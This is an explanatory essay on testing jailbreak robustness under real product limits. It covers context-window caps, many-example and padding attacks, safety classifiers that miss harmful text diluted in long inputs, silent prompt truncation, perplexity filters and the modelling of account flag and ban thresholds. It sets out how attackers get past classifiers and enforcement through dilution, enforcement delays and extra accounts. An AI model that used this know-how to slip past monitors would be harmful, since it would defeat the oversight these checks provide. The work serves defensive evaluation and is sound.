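A model's context window is the most tokens it can hold at once. A user's new message shares the window with everything else the model has to read or write:

room for a new message = context window − system prompt − conversation history − files and tool results − room kept for the answer

Suppose a business runs an assistant on a model with a 32,000-token window. The system prompt takes 2,000 tokens, the product documents 6,000 and the conversation so far 12,000, and the business reserves 4,000 for the answer. That leaves 8,000 tokens for the next message. If the chat box accepts only 1,000, that cap limits the message, rather than the model's window.

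A limit on message length doesn't limit the total input, because earlier messages and uploaded files stay in the context window. A test should therefore apply the product's limits on both message length and total input.

The gap between what a model can read and what a product accepts is often large. These are the figures that AI Toolbox took from OpenAI's own pages on 9 September 2026:

| Where the model runs | Total window in tokens |
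|---|---|
| ChatGPT free plan, instant model | 27,000 |
| ChatGPT Go, Plus and Business plans, instant model | 54,000 |
| ChatGPT Pro and Enterprise plans, instant model | 128,000 |
| ChatGPT Go, Plus, Business and Enterprise plans, reasoning model | 256,000 |
| ChatGPT Pro plan, reasoning model | 400,000 |
| Developer interface, GPT-6 Astra or GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,050,000 |

A Plus customer therefore gets about a quarter of the window that a developer gets with GPT-5.6 Sol, and can't use all 256,000 tokens for input. OpenAI's June 2026 help article *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* split that window into 128,000 tokens of input and 128,000 of output, and the Pro plan's 400,000 into 272,000 and 128,000. A tester who relied on the 256,000 figure and sent 200,000-token prompts would be testing input that the product didn't accept.

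Published limits also change and sometimes disagree. In June, OpenAI listed a window of 16,000 tokens for the free plan's instant model and 32,000 for Plus. Its article on Enterprise accounts listed a reasoning window of 196,000 tokens, while its general article listed 256,000 for all paid plans. By 4 December 2026, the general article had become *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* and no longer listed any windows. It's safer to measure the limit by sending harmless text of increasing length until the product rejects it or loses track of the beginning, and to publish the date with the result.

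### Why long prompts matter for safety

Some jailbreaks need long prompts. In a many-example attack, the prompt contains invented exchanges in which a chatbot answers harmful requests, followed by the attacker's real request. Anil and colleagues found in 2024 that success rises with the number of examples, so a cap on prompt length limits how strong the attack can get. If each example takes 150 tokens, a 4,000-token cap holds 26 examples and a 200,000-token window about 1,300. The free ChatGPT window would hold at most 180, and GPT-6 Astra's developer interface 7,000, before subtracting space for the system prompt and the answer.

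Some tests of this attack don't come near those numbers. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) evaluated a defence on eight models with context windows of 8,000 to a million tokens. Its prompts averaged between 1,647 and 5,330 tokens, including the defence's own text. On Gemini 2.0 Flash, the average prompt filled about half a percent of the window. Results at that length are a fair guide to a product with a short message limit, but not to one that accepts hundreds of pages.

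Adding harmless text can also change how a model responds to a harmful request. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested four models as agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with software tools. They gave the agents harmful tasks with up to 200,000 tokens of padding, mostly random tokens. GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, refused about 5% of the tasks without padding and nearly 40% with the most padding. xAI's Grok 4 Fast started at about 80% and refused less as the padding grew. The abstract gives its final rate as about 10%, but the results section describes it as half the starting rate, which would be about 40%. GPT-5 refused most tasks at every padding length.

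With 200,000 tokens of padding, Grok 4 Fast scored zero even on the harmless versions of the tasks, so it didn't become more useful to an attacker. GPT-4.1-nano's score on the harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of its extra refusals. A tester who measured only refusals would have called GPT-4.1-nano safer and Grok 4 Fast more dangerous, when both had mostly become worse at the tasks. Running the harmless tasks at every prompt length avoids this mistake.

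Padding with ordinary prose hurt GPT-4.1-nano less than padding with random tokens did, and padding after the task did more damage than padding before it. The study used only the easiest tasks, with hints and step-by-step instructions, so it provides little evidence about how long inputs affect an agent that has to plan for itself.

Long inputs can also weaken a system prompt that tells the model to refuse. *Constitutional adapters*, a 2026 paper on defences that work while a model is running, tested four published jailbreaks with different amounts of padding. With short inputs, a safety system prompt was competitive with defences that adjust the model's internal activity at every token. As the padding grew, the model eventually did worse with the safety prompt than without it, while the defences applied at every token remained effective. A test that uses only short prompts would overstate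 the safety of a product that relies on its system prompt and lets people paste in long documents.

### Classifiers that miss harmful text in long inputs

Developers train most safety classifiers on short text. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) placed short harmful texts inside harmless Wikipedia passages and increased the total length from 256 to 32,768 words, or about 44,000 tokens. It tested 15 classifiers, counting strict and loose modes of the same model separately. The share of harmful inputs that the classifiers caught fell by 50 percentage points on average. The share of harmless inputs that they passed fell by only about one point, so a company that monitored only false alarms would not notice the drop in detection.

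The decline varied a great deal. This is the share of harmful inputs that five of the classifiers caught:

| Classifier | 256 words | 1,024 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard 20B | 83.7% | 81.6% | 81.3% | 68.9% |
| PolyGuard 7B | 91.9% | 89.2% | 87.0% | 50.3% |
| WildGuard 7B | 86.4% | 76.3% | 13.7% | 0.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66.1% | 37.7% | 25.9% | 14.5% |
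| Llama Guard 4 12B | 55.5% | 25.1% | 9.1% | 7.3% |

WildGuard was slightly better than GPT-OSS-SafeGuard at 256 words and nearly useless at 4,096, so a benchmark of short prompts can lead developers to choose the wrong classifier for a product that accepts long ones. Length can also affect the judge. *Fair ASR* used Llama Guard 4 as its judge, and a judge that misses harmful passages in long responses will understate the ASR. The effect of length there was probably smaller than in the table, because an answer that complies with a harmful request is usually harmful for much of its length.

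Classifiers miss more harmful text in long prompts partly because of length itself, but mostly because of dilution, meaning that the harmful part becomes a smaller share of the prompt. When Chen and colleagues filled the whole input with copies of the harmful text, the share of prompts caught fell from 85.4% at 256 words to 67.5% at 32,768. With Wikipedia filler, it fell from 76.0% to 25.1%. The classifiers caught about 32% of cases when the harmful part made up less than 0.5% of a prompt, compared with 74% when it made up at least half. Two tests with the same length cap can therefore differ greatly in difficulty, so testers should report roughly how much of each prompt is harmful.

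One remedy is to split the input into pieces, check each one, and flag the whole input if any piece looks harmful. Chen and colleagues tried this on six classifiers, with pieces of 64 to 512 words and settings chosen for each input length. Without splitting, the classifiers' catch rate for many-example prompts fell from 93.3% to 39.4% as the prompts grew sixteenfold. With splitting, they caught all of them.

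Splitting takes more computing, and false alarms build up with every piece, as a judge's mistakes do with every retry. A 32,768-word document makes 64 pieces of 512 words. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag 47% of harmless documents of that length. In the experiment, splitting still improved a combined score for missed and false detections from 64.9 to 82.0. But a service that handles contracts or medical records should measure its own false alarms before adopting the method.

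Splitting also can't catch a harmful purpose that becomes clear only when someone reads the pieces together. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) describes a test that scatters fragments of a harmful objective through contexts of up to 64,000 tokens. A test that uses only self-contained harmful passages will make splitting look more effective than it is.

Sometimes a classifier gives no usable verdict. On many-example prompts, 88.1% of the outputs from the classifier YuFeng-XGuard were unreadable because the examples had disrupted its answer format. Chen and colleagues counted these as misses. In a real product, the result depends on whether the company blocks or allows a prompt when the classifier fails, so the test has to copy that rule.

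### When software cuts the prompt

Software may shorten an overlong prompt without warning, so a test can measure something quite different from what its report describes.

*Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) examines a filter that compares each new prompt with 100 stored examples of allowed and rejected prompts. One of the filter's two comparison methods uses a small text encoder that reads only the first 256 tokens. In one benchmark, every input had a long passage followed by a question and the answer to be checked. In more than 60% of the inputs between 257 and 1,000 tokens, and in all longer inputs, the encoder didn't read the question and answer but still returned a score.

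Truncation did no visible damage on another benchmark, where the task was to spot harmful content. Ronchetti measured how often a harmful prompt got a higher risk score than a harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On prompts over 1,000 tokens, the truncating encoder scored 0.81, while the other half of the filter, which used the hidden states of a model that had read the full prompt, scored 0.59. The harmful topic ran throughout these prompts, so the first 256 tokens were enough to reveal it. A tester who used only prompts like these could easily conclude that the 256-token limit was harmless.

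The same doubt can arise about a jailbreak result, as in the October 2026 study by Nguyen and colleagues. They ran Llama 2 and Vicuna in Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, with the context length set to 2,048 tokens. One of their attacks put twenty example exchanges in front of each request. At 150 tokens each, the examples would take 3,000 tokens. If the request and answer together needed 350 tokens, the examples could average at most about 85 tokens each. With Qwen3 as the judge, the attack succeeded on none of the requests to Llama 2. On Vicuna it succeeded on 44%, compared with 24% for the plain request.

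The paper doesn't state whether Ollama cut any of these prompts. The results hold if the examples were short, but if they were long, the results may describe an attack with perhaps a dozen examples, and Llama 2's zero is weaker evidence than it looks. Readers can raise this question only because Nguyen and colleagues published the context length, which many papers omit.

To settle it, a reader would need the full text of each prompt, its length under each model's own tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), and the number of prompt tokens that Ollama reported processing. The reader would also need to know which end Ollama cuts, since that determines how the error affects the score:

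| What the software drops | Likely effect on the measured success rate |
|---|---|
| A system prompt that tells the model to refuse | Too high |
| The earliest examples in a many-example attack | Too low, because the attack is weaker than reported |
| The request at the end | Too low, because the model has nothing harmful to answer |
| The end of the answer | Too low, if the judge requires a complete answer |

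Llama 2 can read 4,096 tokens, so rerunning the attack with a longer context would be a simple check. A tester can also put one harmless code word at the start of a long prompt and another at the end, and ask the model to repeat both.

In the padding study, Hadeliya and colleagues list an input limit of 128,000 tokens for DeepSeek-V3.1 but report its results with 200,000 tokens of padding. The company hosting the model may have offered a longer window or truncated the prompts, but the paper's main text doesn't explain which.

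Truncating a conversation can make a test more realistic. When a conversation outgrows the context window, ChatGPT often stops showing the model the earliest messages without notifying the user, according to AI Toolbox. A test of ChatGPT should drop the same text in the same order.

### Limits on how a prompt reads

A company can also reject prompts because of their form. A filter can catch the near-gibberish that automated searches for jailbreaks produce by measuring perplexity, or how poorly a language model predicts each next token. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to testing by counting a jailbreak only if its text looks natural enough.

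They estimated how likely each token is to follow the one before it by counting pairs in a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code, scientific papers and Reddit posts. They add one to every count so that an unseen pair doesn't get a probability of zero. The filter then slides along the prompt and scores each run of eight tokens:

perplexity = (1/P₂ × 1/P₃ × … × 1/P₈)^(1/7)

P₂ is the probability of the second token given the first, P₃ is the probability of the third given the second, and so on. The filter rejects a prompt if any run of eight tokens scores 38,276 or more, which means roughly that each token had a one-in-38,000 chance of following the one before it. Boreiko and colleagues chose this threshold so that 99.9% of natural text passes.

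In the rest of the threat model, the attacker sends a single message to a chatbot with a safety system prompt. The attacker can't change the system prompt or write the beginning of the answer, but may inspect the model's parameters. The testers record the total computation used. They preferred token-pair counts to a neural network's predictions because the counts set the same limit for every target model. Looking up counts also takes little computation and shows exactly which pair of tokens made a prompt fail.

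Boreiko and colleagues ran five attacks on ten open-weight models with 300 HarmBench requests. Without the filter, the two attacks that search for strings of tokens averaged success rates of 89% and 28%. When the researchers applied the filter to the prompts these attacks had already produced, the rates fell to almost zero. They then rebuilt the two attacks to account for the filter, and the averages were 82% and 24%. Success rates for the other three attacks, which write more readable prompts, dropped by at most three percentage points with the filter, but they averaged only 10% to 22% without it.

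The gap supports Chao and colleagues' warning that replayed prompts give only a lower bound. The filter protected some models more than others. On Llama 2 7B, it cut the strongest attack's success rate from 82% to 63%. In a smaller run of 50 requests with a stricter threshold, the attack had trouble getting above 25%, but that threshold would also block about one natural text in 20, which few products could tolerate.

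Even the lenient threshold rejects a lot of ordinary writing in some languages. When Boreiko and colleagues translated their 300 requests, the filter blocked 0.3% of the English versions, 26.3% of the Spanish, 29.0% of the German and 68.7% of the Finnish. They consider this a reasonably good result for a filter built on mostly English text, but a product that rejected more than a quarter of German messages would be unusable in Germany. The filter rejected no Chinese or Korean prompts, which could mean that it handles those languages well or that it barely filters them. The test didn't include gibberish in either language, so it can't show which.

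False alarms also build up in long documents. Suppose one short prompt in 1,000 fails and a short prompt has about 20 runs of eight tokens. If failures were independent, a natural document of 20,000 tokens would fail about 63% of the time. The real figure would be lower because unusual text tends to cluster. Still, a threshold set on short prompts shouldn't be used for long ones.

It isn't clear how many deployed systems filter prompts by perplexity. Boreiko and colleagues note that NVIDIA recommends a perplexity check to developers in the documentation for its guardrail software, but this doesn't show that any large chat service uses one. OpenAI's December 2026 help article mentions "real-time checks and monitoring" for GPT-5.6 but doesn't describe any check on how natural the text is. Testers should apply a perplexity limit only when the product has one, because otherwise the limit will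 rule out attacks that work on the real system. Reporting filtered results as an addition to the unfiltered ones is still useful for comparing attacks, since it shows how much each depends on strange text.

### Choosing a length cap

A tight cap on prompt length reduces the compute a test needs and makes it easy to repeat on small models. But a company that tests only at 4,000 tokens learns nothing about the many-example attacks that its developer interface would allow. If the product is a chat box with a small limit, a test that permits a million tokens may count successes from prompts that no customer could send.

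The best solution is to report the success rate at several caps, with the same requests, judge and attempt budget each time. Three caps are usually enough: a small one that every tester can use, such as 4,000 tokens; the measured input limit of the product; and the most that the developer interface accepts. Suppose an attack succeeds on 12% of requests at 4,000 tokens, 15% at 27,000 and 40% at a million. The company could reasonably report 15% for its free chat service, but anyone building on the developer interface needs the 40% figure.

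At each length cap, tests should let the attacker send prompts of any length up to the limit. An attacker allowed a million tokens can still send a short prompt, so a higher cap can't put them at a disadvantage. If testers always fill the whole window, the measured attack success rate may fall as the cap rises because the model loses track of the task. A larger window would then wrongly look safer than a smaller one.

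Testers should also redesign each attack to fit under the cap instead of letting the software shorten it. At a 4,000-token cap, for example, they can cut an attack from 1,000 examples to 26, leaving 100 tokens for the request. If a method can't work at that length, the report should list it as unavailable under that cap, not as resisted by the model.

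## Flags, bans and alert thresholds

Under account enforcement, unlike a fixed attempt budget, the number of tries an attacker gets depends on what they send and whether the monitor flags it. The monitor flags messages that look like misuse, and after enough flags the company warns the user or closes the account. To copy this, a tester needs two alert thresholds, the classifier score that raises a flag and the number of flags that leads to a ban. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google describe their enforcement in some detail but publish neither number.

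### What providers disclose

OpenAI gives the fullest account in *Safety checks*, a guide for developers. The company sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. An organisation that repeatedly reaches the high levels gets an error and a warning email, and if the requests continue past a time limit, usually seven days, it loses access to the model. Developers can attach a safety identifier to each request, a stable code for the person using their product. OpenAI can then block that person instead of the whole organisation, though it says it currently can't reverse such a block. As a milder step, OpenAI can hold back an answer while it runs further checks.

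OpenAI has similar rules for cyber misuse. According to its *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI can suspend an organisation's access while it reviews suspicious activity above "defined thresholds". If the organisation uses safety identifiers, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. OpenAI also warns that its systems may occasionally flag legitimate security research.

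Anthropic warns developers based on "ongoing thresholds" of violations across their whole account, according to its *Safeguards warnings and appeals*. Google's *Abuse monitoring* covers the developer interface for its Gemini models. Automated systems scan usage, and staff may review a project that keeps looking suspicious. Google keeps prompts and answers for 55 days for this purpose.

| Service | Published trigger | Published consequences |
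|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 checks | High risk thresholds reached "repeatedly" | Error and warning email, then loss of access if the requests continue |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity checks | Activity above "defined thresholds" | Temporary loss of access during review |
| Anthropic, developer interface | "Ongoing thresholds" of violations | Warnings, with bans possible for repeated violations |
| Google, Gemini developer interface | "Consistently exhibits suspicious activity" | Possible manual review, then anything from an email to account closure |

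Microsoft also looks at patterns when it monitors its cloud version of OpenAI's models. Its *Abuse monitoring* says the system scores the frequency and severity of harmful content, among other things. A tester couldn't work out from any of these descriptions when an account would be closed. The secrecy is understandable, since an attacker who knew the limit could stop just short of it.

Enforcement can differ between routes to the same model and between customers on the same route. Google logs every prompt to and response from Claude Fable and GPT Astra on its cloud service for up to 30 days, though some customers can be exempted if the model provider approves. For Google's own models, customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement are exempt from human review by default, but customers on the standard online terms are not. A ban rule measured on one company's chat service may therefore not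 apply to a business that uses the model through another company's cloud.

Rate limits apply even to users who are never flagged. When Anthropic restored access to Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, most paid plans included it for up to half of their weekly usage limits. A test can represent such an allowance as a maximum number of attempts and end each run when the attacker is banned or reaches that maximum, whichever comes first.

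On-screen notices are a poor guide to the number of flags. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* explains that a notice about an extra check doesn't by itself mean that OpenAI has found a violation, so a tester who counts notices may be counting events that don't affect the account.

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026. The January 2026 edition listed 1.45 million for July to December 2025, and the August 2025 edition listed 690,000 for January to June 2025. These totals are little help in setting a threshold because they combine all reasons for a ban, including signing up from a country Anthropic doesn't serve.

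Appeals are slightly more informative about mistaken bans. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and overturned 42,000 bans, about 11% of appeals. In the second half of 2024, it received 36,000 appeals and overturned 1,500 bans, or about 4%, according to Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025). Most banned users never appeal. Some presumably know why they were banned and others don't bother, so the true share of mistaken bans could be well above or below either figure.

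### Monitoring sets of queries

In its 2025 recommendations, Anthropic asked for monitors that examine sets of queries. These monitors must pick out a suspicious subset from a much larger pool and work out the overall task from small steps that may each look innocent.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a weak warning sign appears in 10% of an attacker's messages and 2% of an ordinary user's. A monitor that acts on single messages would catch 10% of the attacker's messages and wrongly flag 2% of the ordinary user's. If it instead waits for 100 messages and acts on accounts with at least seven warning signs, it catches about 88% of attackers and wrongly flags about 0.4% of ordinary users. This assumes that the signs appear independently, which is optimistic. Counting warning signs is also easier than the task Anthropic described, because the monitor doesn't have to work out what the messages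 mean together.

Anthropic has since put a version of the idea into use. Its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes hierarchical summarisation, in which software summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries for signs of misuse by the account. Anthropic uses it to watch for harmful cyber activity and misuse of the feature that lets Claude operate a computer. It gives automated influence operations as an example of something that might look like a violation only in aggregate. The description includes no detection or false-alarm rate, so it doesn't show how well the system works.

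The usual jailbreak test can't measure this kind of monitor because it sends each harmful request separately, with no account history. In a suitable test, testers would mix the full account histories of simulated attackers with those of ordinary users. They would then report the share of attacking accounts the monitor caught, how many messages each had sent when it was caught, and the share of ordinary accounts flagged. The simulated attackers should pursue projects that take many steps, since the monitor needs a set of messages to examine.

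### A budget that ends at a ban

In a simple model, the attacker can keep trying until the company closes the account, instead of having a fixed number of attempts. Each attempt succeeds with probability p and raises a flag with probability q, and the company closes the account at the k-th flag.

Consider the time until the next flag. On any attempt, the attacker succeeds with probability p, or fails and gets a flag with probability (1 − p) × q. If neither happens, the attacker is back where they started and tries again. The chance that success comes before the next flag is therefore the chance of success divided by the chance that something happens:

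s = p ÷ (p + q − p × q)

To fail completely, the attacker has to lose this race k times in a row, so

P(success before the k-th flag) = 1 − (1 − s)^k

With invented values of p = 0.01 and q = 0.05, s is 0.01 ÷ 0.0595, or about 17%. The attacker therefore has a 17% chance of getting an answer if the account closes at the first flag, and a 60% chance if it closes at the fifth.

These formulas count an answer as a success even if the same attempt raises a flag, because the attacker has already read the answer. If the product withholds every flagged answer, s(1 − q) replaces s, and the two results become 16% and 58%.

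The table keeps p at 1% and varies the other two numbers. All the figures are illustrations.

| Chance that an attempt raises a flag (q) | Ban at 1st flag | Ban at 3rd flag | Ban at 5th flag | Ban at 10th flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 88% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 17% | 42% | 60% | 84% |
| 20% | 5% | 14% | 22% | 39% |
| 50% | 2% | 6% | 10% | 18% |
| 100% | 1% | 3% | 5% | 10% |

The last row is the invented product from earlier sections, whose monitor flagged every attempt. In the other rows the attacker gets more than k tries. At q = 5%, an account that closes at the fifth flag lasts 100 attempts on average. A fixed budget of 100 attempts gives a slightly higher success rate, 63% against 60%, because closing early by chance lowers the success rate more than lasting longer raises it. Adding a usage allowance of 100 attempts that never renews would lower the 60% to about 55%.

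When p and q are both small, s is close to p ÷ (p + q), so the result depends almost entirely on their ratio. A developer who cuts p from 1% to 0.1% while q stays at 5% reduces the attacker's chance under a five-flag rule from 60% to about 9%. If q also fell tenfold, the chance would return to 60%. This could happen with a monitor that reads only the model's answers, since firmer refusals contain less to flag. Developers should measure q again whenever they retrain the model.

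The 60% is the chance of getting an answer to one request from one account. A test that starts each of 100 harmful requests on a fresh account would report an attack success rate (ASR) of 60%, or about 60 answers. An attacker with one account has to spread the same five flags over all 100 requests, so they make about 100 attempts in total and average about one answer. The test should reset the account only as often as the threat model allows.

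In the use phase, the same attacker would get about 80 answers before the fifth flag if the jailbreak worked on 80% of tries and each try still had a 5% chance of raising a flag.

### What changes when the assumptions fail

The formulas assume that every attempt is equally likely to succeed and equally likely to be flagged, that the company acts immediately, and that the attacker has one account. Each assumption is wrong for some real products. The table shows how much each one matters for a five-flag rule with p averaging 1% and q averaging 5%.

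| Change to the model | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Half the requests succeed on 1.9% of tries, half on 0.1% | 45% |
| Half the attackers raise flags on 10% of tries, half never do | 69% |
| q rises to 20% after the second flag | 40% |
| The account stays open for 50 more attempts after the fifth flag | 76% |
| The account stays open for 200 more attempts | 95% |
| The attacker has two accounts | 84% |

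The drop to 45% reflects the same pooling error. When requests differ in difficulty, using an average p overstates the attacker's success. A tester can instead average the result over the Beta distribution that Feng and colleagues fit.

Differences in q have the opposite effect. A monitor with an average flag rate of 5% may catch one style of attack often and another never, and attackers who use the second can keep going until they succeed or reach a usage limit. Testers should therefore report q for each type of attack and measure it on failed attempts, because flags on those attempts can get an account banned before the first success. A monitor that flags every harmful answer but no refusals would score well on a set of successful jailbreaks without slowing the search for one.

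The chance of a flag can also change during an attack. According to Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety*, the company may temporarily make its detection more sensitive for users who repeatedly break the rules, and relax it after a period with few or no violations. The formula handles this if each flag gets its own s:

P(success before the k-th flag) = 1 − (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − s_k)

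A filter that becomes stricter probably lowers p too, which would make 40% too high. The model also does not account for time, whereas real rules may count only recent flags. Testers who simulate such a rule have to state how fast their attacker sends messages, because a hundred attempts in an hour may have different consequences from a hundred in a month.

Instant enforcement is the assumption that matters most in the table. OpenAI's usual seven days and Google's manual reviews both suggest that an account can stay open for some time after the monitor first notices something. If the attacker makes D more attempts before the account closes, their chance of success becomes

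1 − (1 − s)^k × (1 − p)^D

A large D can undo the benefit of a strict flag limit. With q = 5% and a ban at the first flag, the attacker's chance of success is 17% if the ban is immediate and 89% if it takes effect 200 attempts later. The formula overstates the risk if the company blocks individual answers during the review, as OpenAI sometimes does.

Two accounts with five flags each give an attacker the same total as one account with ten. Anthropic says it has defences against fraudulent sign-ups, and OpenAI asks developers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts in their products. Neither company publishes a success rate for these measures, so testers have to take the number of accounts from the threat model.

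### What a strict rule costs ordinary users

A ban at the first flag looks best in the attacker's table, but monitors also flag harmless messages. Suppose the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of them, and an ordinary user sends 1,000 messages a month. The user then collects one false flag a month on average. If false flags occur independently, the chance of at least k in a month is very close to

1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2! + … + m^(k−1)/(k−1)!)

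where m is the average number, here 1. A five-flag rule wrongly hits about 0.37% of ordinary accounts each month, and a one-flag rule about 63%.

| Ban at flag number (k) | Attacker's chance of an answer (p = 1%, q = 5%) | Ordinary accounts wrongly hit each month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 63% |
| 2 | 31% | 26% |
| 3 | 42% | 8% |
| 5 | 60% | 0.37% |
| 10 | 84% | about 1 in 9 million |

These figures are illustrative, since providers don't publish their false-flag rates. Small monthly rates also add up. At 0.37% a month, about 4% of ordinary accounts would reach five flags within a year. On a service with a million ordinary accounts, about 3,700 would reach five flags each month. If the service also had 100 attackers, about 97% of the accounts that reached five flags would belong to innocent people, even if the monitor caught every attacker.

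This is a good reason for a person to review an account before the company closes it, but the attacker may be able to keep trying during the review. A company can reduce this trade-off by acting on the message immediately and on the account more slowly, for example by withholding the suspicious answer while a reviewer looks at the account's history.

A rule that counts flags harms heavy users most. A developer whose software sends 10,000 harmless messages a month gets ten false flags on average and has a 97% chance of getting at least five. A security researcher who sends 1,000 messages has the same chance if the monitor wrongly flags 1% of them.

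If 5% of accounts had that 1% rate and the others had a rate low enough to keep the average at 0.1%, the five-flag rule would wrongly hit about 4.9% of all accounts, about thirteen times the 0.37% in the table. Almost all of these accounts would belong to the security researchers. An average false-flag rate is therefore not enough to choose k, and testers should report the rate for the groups most likely to raise false flags.

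*Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, describes a warning that a developer received while building ordinary business software, which commonly involves login systems, backups and administrative tools. OpenAI's reply to the developer's appeal didn't identify the prompt that caused the warning or the rule it broke. This is only the developer's account of one case, but it shows that a mistaken warning can leave a user with no idea what to change.

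### The Fable 5 safety margin

Anthropic has described how it moved a score threshold, but has not given the score. It released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers that block requests for dangerous cyber work. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately sets these classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this extra band the safety margin. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, accepting that it would block more harmless requests in order to miss fewer harmful ones.

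Because of this margin, a jailbreak that gets past the classifier may only give the attacker something that Anthropic had blocked as a precaution. Anthropic says this was true of the jailbreaks reported by the end of June, including the one that led the US government to restrict the model on 12 June. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic tested less capable models, several found the same flaws, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration.

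That is the company's assessment of its own product. It matters for measurement, though, because a test that counts every bypass of the classifier as a success would treat this case like help with ransomware. Testers can avoid the problem by sorting requests before the test begins. Anthropic uses four categories:

| Category | Example | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware | Block all of it |
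| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits | Block it until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as part of the margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, managing software updates | Allow it, with some mistaken blocks |

Reporting ASR separately for each of the first three rows would show whether attackers reach the core harms or only the margin. The share of requests blocked in the last two rows would show the downside of having the margin.

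In response to Amazon's report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. If every blocked attempt counted as a flag, an attacker using the technique would have about a 5% chance of getting an answer under a five-flag rule. Anthropic doesn't explain whether blocked requests count towards a ban. Counting those in the margin would be harsh, since the company expects most of them to be harmless. The score that blocks an answer can differ from the score that counts against an account, so a test should record them separately.

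A wider margin may make bans little more effective if the company has to raise its flag limit to compensate. Suppose, as an invented example, that widening it doubles q from 5% to 10% and triples false flags from 0.1% to 0.3%, and that every block counts as a flag. With a five-flag rule, the wider margin would cut the attacker's chance of success from 60% to 38%, but the company would wrongly ban 18% of ordinary accounts each month. To bring wrongful bans back to about 0.4%, it would have to allow nine flags, and the attacker's chance would then be 58%. The wider margin would still block more harmful answers directly, which is the purpose Anthropic gives for it.

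Retraining a classifier can reduce false flags without letting more harmful requests through, which moving its threshold can't do. At launch, Fable 5 blocked almost all biology questions. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company added more detail about harmless uses to the rules from which the classifier learns, then retrained it. In Anthropic's tests, the system passed about 85% fewer biology requests to a less capable model. The company says the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research, but it gives no before-and-after figures for missed harmful requests, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from a better classifier and how much from a more permissive one. Anthropic still redirects requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists gained less than people asking about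 their lab results.

Some safeguards may act without notifying users. An outside tester may mistake the effect of such a safeguard for a weak answer from the model, and so undercount blocks on both harmful and harmless prompts. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had decided to make Fable 5's safeguards for frontier AI development visible to users, and that a spokesperson apologised for having made "the wrong tradeoff". The spokesperson also warned that false positives might increase while the company refined the classifiers.

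### Harmless prompts in the test

A monitor that flagged every message would look excellent in a test with only harmful requests, because q would be 100%. It would also close the accounts of harmless users within an afternoon of use. Testers therefore need to include harmless prompts, as JailbreakBench did for refusals, but measuring a false-flag rate takes far more of them.

By the 3 ÷ n rule, a monitor that flags none of JailbreakBench's 100 harmless requests could still have a false-flag rate of nearly 3%. At 3%, an ordinary user who sends 1,000 messages a month would get 30 false flags. A tester needs about 3,000 harmless messages with no flags to show that the rate is below 0.1%. Measuring a rate of about 0.1% to within a fifth of its value takes roughly 100,000 harmless messages.

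Those messages should come from two separate sets. A sample of ordinary use gives the flag rate needed to estimate how many customers the rule would affect. A set of near misses, such as a nurse's questions about overdoses or a programmer's questions about a known flaw, shows how well the monitor distinguishes harmless requests from similar harmful ones. Near misses are flagged more often than normal traffic, so using their rate in the formula for ordinary accounts would greatly exaggerate the number of wrongful bans.

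Some harmless content that triggers filters is content a tester would not think to include. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's safety filters* notes that git commit hashes, the strings of letters and digits that identify software versions, can trigger the filters because they resemble coded text. Programmers paste these strings often, but a benign test set made of polite questions would omit them. Recorded sessions from consenting users would be better. They also suit monitors that evaluate many messages together, because false flags tend to cluster in one person's work. For those monitors, the tester should report the share of accounts wrongly flagged as well as the share of messages.

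The harmless and harmful prompts must go through the same version of the monitor at the same threshold. Otherwise a company could report the attacker's chance of success at a strict setting and the false-flag rate at a lenient one, even though no single setting produces both numbers.

### Reporting results when the threshold is secret

Testers outside the company don't know q or k, and any single guess could be badly wrong. They can instead report the ASR for a range of values, such as bans at one, three, five and ten flags and no ban at all. For q, they can use values such as 5%, 20% and 50%, or measure it on their own monitor if they have one.

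A range is useful because some conclusions hold across most of it. Suppose a company wants an attacker with p = 1% to have less than a 10% chance of getting an answer from one account. At q = 50% it can allow five flags, and at q = 20% only two. At q = 5% even a one-flag rule is too lenient, and ordinary users would already find that rule unbearable, so the company would need a better monitor or a more robust model instead of a stricter limit. An outsider can work this out without knowing the company's rule.

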